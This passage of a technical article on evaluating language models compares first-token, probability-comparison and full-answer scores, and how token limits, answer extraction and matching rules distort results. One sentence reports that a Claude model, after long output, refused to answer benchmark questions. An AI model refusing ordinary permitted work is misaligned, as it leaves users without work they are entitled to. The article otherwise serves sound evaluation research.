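Choosing between two answers is easier than producing one, because the model only has to rank the right answer above one alternative instead of above everything else it might write. An extreme case comes from Hu and Frank's reasoning problems, such as one in which a chair and a coat cost $13 together and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The coat costs $1.50, but $3 is a tempting wrong answer. On such problems, the small models slightly preferred the right answer to the tempting one but preferred other answers much more strongly, so they could pass the comparison even though they were unlikely to write the right answer.

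Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, compared multiple-choice and written answers on the same hard mathematics problems. Qwen2.5-7B scored much higher on multiple choice, and in 85% of the disagreements, only the multiple-choice test gave credit. In that test, the model could see all the options and rule some out. It can't do this in the story test because the program scores each continuation separately.

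Summing the probabilities causes another problem. The two continuations about Emma's wallet differ in where she takes it from and where she puts it next, but only the first depends on the wallet's location. In the invented figures below, each word between the two containers has the same probability in both versions.

| Continuation | Taken from | Put into | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| correct | box, 0.20 | bag, 0.30 | 0.060 |
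| wrong | bag, 0.30 | basket, 0.10 | 0.030 |

The model passes, although it assigns a higher probability to the bag, where the wallet used to be, than to the box. A comparison at the first container alone would count this as an error. First-token accuracy would be stricter still, because if "floor" had a probability of 0.40 at that point, the model's top choice would be neither container. With different probabilities, the second container could also turn a pass into a failure.

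*Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by ending each story just before the location and comparing only the two possible words. Its stories also involve a moved object, but the missing word is where a character believes the object is. Both locations are mentioned equally often, so a model can't succeed by favoring the one mentioned more. The best of 41 models, from the OLMo 2 13B group, was right 74.5% of the time, and people were right 82.7% of the time. Reasoning about beliefs adds difficulty, so this doesn't contradict the results on tidying, but it shows that human-level scores on one kind of story may not carry over to another.

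Some of the tidying stories are easier than others. At level 1 the story names only one container, so the wrong continuation must name one that never appeared. The same is true of the published examples for two more of the eleven kinds of story. If those examples are typical, a model that simply preferred containers mentioned in the story would pass all three kinds and half of the rest, scoring 64%. This shortcut can't explain scores near 90%. Familiar pairings of objects and containers can't explain them either, because replacing the objects with nonsense words changed accuracy by less than three points.

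Luck also makes the two formats hard to compare. A model that guesses passes half of the probability trials, so the tuned OLMo 2 1B would score 78% if it could identify the location in 56% of stories and guessed in the rest. If it never wrote the right location by luck, its written score of 55.3% would then show almost no drop in ability. But a model that picked at random from the containers named in each story would be right about 38% of the time. If OLMo guessed that way whenever it was unsure, it would score 55.3% by producing the location in only 28% of stories and guessing in the rest. The 23-point gap between its scores could therefore reflect almost no hidden ability or a great deal.

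A good probability score shows that the events of the story affect the model's predictions in the right direction, but not that the model would give the location if asked. A good written score does show that, at least for the prompt in question. A bad written score has several possible causes, which reading the wrong answers would help to separate. A reply that names another container from the story suggests a tracking error, while a reply with no container suggests that the model didn't follow the instructions.

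### Where an object is and what a box contains

Asking about the same situation in a different way can change the score. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, asked 142 people and 46 models about everyday events, offering two possible completions for each question. In one scenario, Ali turns on the stove and the soup gets colder. People could usually work out that the soup must be on the table, but when the question said that the soup was on the table and asked what happened to it, they often failed to choose "colder".

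In the boxes task the model has to say what a container holds, while in the tidying stories it has to say where an object is. This difference affects both how hard the question is and which errors can occur. A wallet is in only one place, so the target set always has one item. If the model gives one location, precision and recall are both 1 or both 0. An outdated location therefore replaces the right one, rather than appearing after it as it could in a list.

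Neither format in the story test can record over-retrieval. In the probability format, the only possible error is assigning the wrong continuation a higher probability. In the written format, a model could answer "bag and box" despite the one-word instruction, and the scoring rule would accept this because it contains "box". High scores on the stories are therefore compatible with the long answers that CodeLlama-13B gave after a removal.

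A location question also takes less work than listing what is in the box. In all the published tidying stories, the answer is the last container named in the sentence that last mentions the object, so a model can find that sentence and ignore the rest, even at level 5. To make the list, it would have to trace every object and then stop at the right point.

An evaluator could recover some of the missing information by asking about every object in a story and grouping the objects by the location the model gives. If the model said that Emma's wallet was still in the bag, the list for the bag would have one object too many and the list for the box one too few. The lists could be wrong much more often than the single answers, since errors on different objects can fall in different stories. Drożdż and Heilbron asked only one question per story, so their results can't be regrouped. Regrouping also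 wouldn't show whether the model can end a list in time, because the evaluator would decide how many objects to ask about.

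## Choosing the score that fits the claim

The seven cases compare different pairs of scores, and the score taken from tokens or probabilities is not always the higher one.

| Section | Scores compared | Higher score | Where answers go wrong | What the gap shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects added to a box | first token, full answer | first token | stop (too early) | the model names a right object and leaves others out |
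| Objects removed from a box | first token, full answer | first token | stop (too late) | the model adds objects that don't belong |
| Long contexts | recall, precision | depends on the model | continuation and stop | some models say too much and others too little |
| Multiple-choice questions | letter probabilities, written choice | usually the written choice | format, sometimes grading | the model often wasn't about to write a letter |
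| Factual questions | first token after an edit, full answer | first token | continuation | forcing the right start doesn't supply the rest |
| Scores that supply the correct answer as they go | teacher-forced, free generation | usually teacher-forced | start, often also stop | the supplied tokens hide the model's own errors |
| Objects in stories | comparison of two continuations, written answer | usually the comparison | format, possibly tracking | choosing between two answers is easier than writing one |

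Which score to trust depends on what the evaluator wants to claim.

### Matching the score to the claim

First-token accuracy suits a claim about what a model computes at one position. Tang and colleagues used it that way to trace circuits, and they say CodeLlama-13B can perform single operations well, "at least for the first prediction token". Without that qualification, their claim would cover the whole task, on which the model's full answers were right 19% of the time after an addition and 32% after a removal.

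A claim that a model can solve a task, or report a complete state, needs full-generation accuracy. Partial credit is a poor substitute, even when testing the best current systems. In *ExtractBench Pro*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) had AI systems fill in structured forms from 100 synthetic business documents, with an average of about 1,440 values per document. They built the documents to be hard, so the error rates don't describe ordinary paperwork. GPT-6 Astra had an average F1 of 96.3% but got only 59 documents entirely right. Claude Opus 5.5 had a lower average F1, 93.1%, but got 61 entirely right.

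Since a perfect document has an F1 of 100%, the other documents must average 91% for GPT-6 Astra and 82% for Claude Opus 5.5. GPT-6 Astra would therefore suit a user who pays for each correction, and Claude Opus 5.5 might suit one who has to recheck any document that contains an error. The second recommendation is uncertain because the systems differ by only two perfect documents, and each system was run only once per document.

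A claim about which items a model retrieves needs recall and precision. Both measures are also useful when the evidence comes from a classifier that reads the model's activations. Tang and colleagues' classifiers, which predicted whether an object was in the queried box, were correct for 89% of the objects mentioned in the prompt. But the average box contains at most one in seven of those objects, so a classifier that always answered "absent" would be correct at least 86% of the time. The recall of 63% and precision of 57% are better evidence that the model has the information, because always answering "absent" would give a recall of zero.

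To score the text that a model copies while reasoning, Fang and colleagues divide its overlap with relevant passages by its overlap with irrelevant ones. Correct answers had higher ratios than incorrect ones in DeepSeek-V3.2 and in five of the six other models they tested.

A claim about hidden ability needs a probability comparison with controls, because chance or a shortcut usually produces some signal. Besides the nonsense words, Drożdż and Heilbron tried unlikely objects such as "justice", and accuracy again hardly changed. They also checked that the changes affected the models' predictions, and found that the altered stories were at least 100 million times less probable than the originals. Ruling out a preference for containers mentioned in the story would need a different control.

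Ruscio and Thompson show how large the chance signal can be. They trained a classifier on one set of questions to pick out the correct first token from a model's middle layers, then tested it on separate questions. On test questions that the model got wrong, the classifier succeeded 27 to 31% of the time, depending on the model. The same kind of classifier, trained with randomly assigned answers, succeeded 10 to 15% of the time. Without this control, an evaluator would have considerably overstated the models' hidden knowledge.

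### How written scores mislead

Full-generation accuracy is the closest of these scores to what a user sees, but it also depends on choices unrelated to the model. Verma ran Qwen3-8B on the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K, changing only the maximum number of output tokens.

| Token limit | Accuracy | Replies that hit the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.08% | 100% |
| 64 | 2.27% | 100% |
| 128 | 4.85% | 99.1% |
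| 256 | 51.55% | 59.2% |
| 512 | 92.04% | 3.0% |
| 1,024 | 93.18% | 0.2% |

The model got one problem right with a limit of eight tokens and more than nine in ten right with a limit of 1,024. An evaluator could have told from the share of replies that hit the limit that the low scores meant very little.

A reply that hits the token limit can still be correct. With a limit of 256 tokens, 40.8% of replies ended on their own but 51.55% were correct, so at least one reply in ten must have given its answer before it was cut off. A generous limit adds few tokens when the model stops on its own. In a related run, raising the limit from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens increased the average reply from 290 tokens to 293 and turned no wrong answers into right ones.

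Models that reason before answering need a much higher token limit. With reasoning turned on and a limit of 256 tokens, Qwen3-8B never reached its answer. It still scored 8.4%, presumably because the scoring program found some correct numbers in the unfinished reasoning.

A limit on output tokens can even reverse a comparison. In one test from *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026), Qwen3-32B counted items in a 100,000-token text. It was right on 22 of 30 prompts without reasoning and 14 of 30 with it. But 12 of the reasoning replies hit a limit of 4,096 tokens, so with a higher limit the reasoning score could have been anywhere from 14 to 26. Nine of those 12 were repeating phrases when they were cut off, which suggests that more tokens wouldn't have corrected all of them.

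The evaluator can raise the token limit to find out whether failures come from the limit or the model. According to *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026), a higher limit improved GPT-5.4's results but helped Claude Opus 4.6 less. Claude had run out of tokens on five questions at a limit of 16,000 and still failed them at 64,000, so those failures came from the model rather than the limit. It ran out again on some, and on the others it wrote 50,000 to 60,000 tokens and then refused to answer.

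Time limits have the same effect on agents. Zhang and colleagues allowed three hours per document. When they applied a 30-minute limit to the same results, Claude Opus 5.5's average F1 fell from 93.1% to 75.4%, and its number of perfect documents fell from 61 to 51.

#### Reading the answer out of the text

A program that extracts answers from replies can fail much more often on one model or test than on another. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that text patterns found no answer in 0.1% of Llama-3 8B's replies to one set of school science questions, but in 25.2% of its replies to GPQA, a much harder set. For a 1.7-billion-parameter EuroLLM model, they found no answer in 97.6% of replies to the school questions. A score near zero there would be almost no evidence of how much science the model knows.

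Evaluators also disagree about how to score an unreadable reply. *PetriBench* (2026) marks it wrong, while *ABCD* (2026) picks an option at random. If a fifth of replies are unreadable, random picks add about 2 points to the score on questions with ten options and about 10 points on true-or-false questions. Random picks can therefore help a model that formats its answers poorly. In *ABCD*, the main answer-extraction pattern matched over 95% of replies from most models but only 70 to 80% from two DeepSeek models, mainly because of details such as missing spaces.

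#### Matching it to the reference

Comparing answers as sets ignores order. This suits a task that asks for the contents of a box, but not the path-finding task, where it would accept the right nodes in an impossible order. Comparing sets also ignores repetition, so "clock, clock, clock" matches a box with one clock.

Comparing answers by position can turn one formatting slip into many errors. *The IOL-AI Challenge* (2026), a contest on linguistics puzzles, scores answers this way, so one missing line can cause every later answer in the group to be marked wrong. Light cleaning, such as removing item labels that the model copied, raised Claude Opus's score from 61.0 to 75.1 and GLM-5.2's from 30.5 to 45.0. Replies that already followed the format kept their scores.

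#### Deciding where it ends

Tang and colleagues used two stopping rules. On the put test, they let the model generate text until its end token, then collected the objects named in the output. On the mixed dataset, they cut the text at any punctuation mark or the first mention of another box.

The punctuation rule can make a score too low, because it cuts a correct list at its first comma. It can also make a score too high. If the box contains only the clock and the model writes "the clock, the jar", the rule removes the jar and the answer passes. On a test of removals, the rule could therefore hide cases where the model still lists an object that was taken out of the box.

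### A procedure for comparing the scores

1. **Check that answers start at the scored position.** Take the fully correct replies and count how many begin with an accepted token, as Ruscio and Thompson did. If the rate is low, change the prompt or score the token where the answer really begins. Look at wrong replies too, since they may open differently.

2. **Run both scores on the same examples.** The simplest way is to save the logits of the first step and the full reply from a single run. Separate runs can differ even with greedy decoding, because small numerical differences can change which token ranks first. When Verma switched the software that computes attention, Qwen3-8B's text changed on 55% of prompts and its accuracy moved from 90.2% to 92.6%. Repeated runs on the same software changed less than 1% of replies.

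3. **Count how many correct starts finish correctly.** Sort every example by whether its first token is right and whether its full answer is right. Similar totals can hide a lot of disagreement. In Ruscio and Thompson's unedited test of Llama-3.1-8B, the two scores were almost equal, but 18 answers started correctly and went wrong, and 16 were right despite a different first token.

4. **Compute recall and precision for each answer, then average them.** Keep the individual values, because an average can't show whether one answer has both kinds of error or different answers have different ones. Decide in advance how to score an empty answer.

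5. **Sort the wrong items.** *Padding to k* has a usable scheme for lists drawn from a document. Each entry is a true item, real text of the wrong kind, or an invention, and the evaluator separately counts the true items that the model left out. Checking only whether an entry occurs in the document isn't enough, since nearly half of the extra entries passed that check when the prompt included a minimum length. The program that sorts the entries needs checking as well. Compared with human labels, the study's own program was right on 98% of the entries it called true but only 69% of those it called invented. One mistake can also produce many wrong items. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, missing a single cap on one row makes 21 of a document's 35 values wrong.

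6. **Vary the prompt and the token limit.** In *Padding to k*, including a minimum length in the prompt raised the share of over-long lists from 34.5% to 55.4% across eight models. Adding that a shorter list was fine brought it slightly below the starting level, but the share of true items left out rose from 17.0% to 24.3%. A prompt that improves precision may do so at the cost of recall, so repeat step 4 for each prompt. Raise the token limit until the score stops changing and few replies reach the limit.

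7. **Read a sample of outputs.** Choose replies at random from those marked right as well as those marked wrong. If 100 random replies contain no scoring errors, the true error rate is probably below 3%. A smaller sample can still catch a broken parser, but it can't support a claim that scoring errors are rare.

### The removal result

After a removal, CodeLlama-13B scored 0.84 on the first token and 0.32 on the full answer, with a recall of 0.83 and a precision of 0.54. The answers should start at the scored position, because the prompt ends in "the" and each object is one token. The two scores probably cover the same prompts. If so, 38% of the answers with a correct first token are fully correct.

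Recall and precision show that the model mostly errs by listing too many objects. The later steps are less complete. Tang and colleagues don't break down the wrong objects by origin. They varied the prompt on the mixed dataset but not on this test, and they don't give this test's stopping rule.

The results support this claim:

When a bare prompt describes one removal and the box isn't empty, CodeLlama-13B usually begins its answer with an object that is still in the box. It gives the exact contents about a third of the time, and on average nearly half of the objects in its answer are wrong.

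They don't support this one:

> CodeLlama-13B handles 84% of removals correctly.

Concluding from the 32% that the model can't handle removals would be just as wrong, since another prompt might have raised that score. Claiming that the model forgets removals would require a count showing that removed objects appear among the wrong items more often than expected by chance.

### What a paper should report

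- The exact model, prompt and worked examples, and the software that ran them.
- The examples behind each score, including any that the evaluator left out.
- For a first-token score, the position and the accepted tokens, and whether they compete with the whole vocabulary or only with each other.
- The decoding method, token limit and stopping rules, with the share of replies that hit the limit.
- The rule for finding the answer in a reply, the share of unreadable replies and how they count.
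- The matching rule, and for lists, recall and precision as well.
- The number of correct starts that became fully correct answers.
- Several complete outputs chosen at random, including failures.
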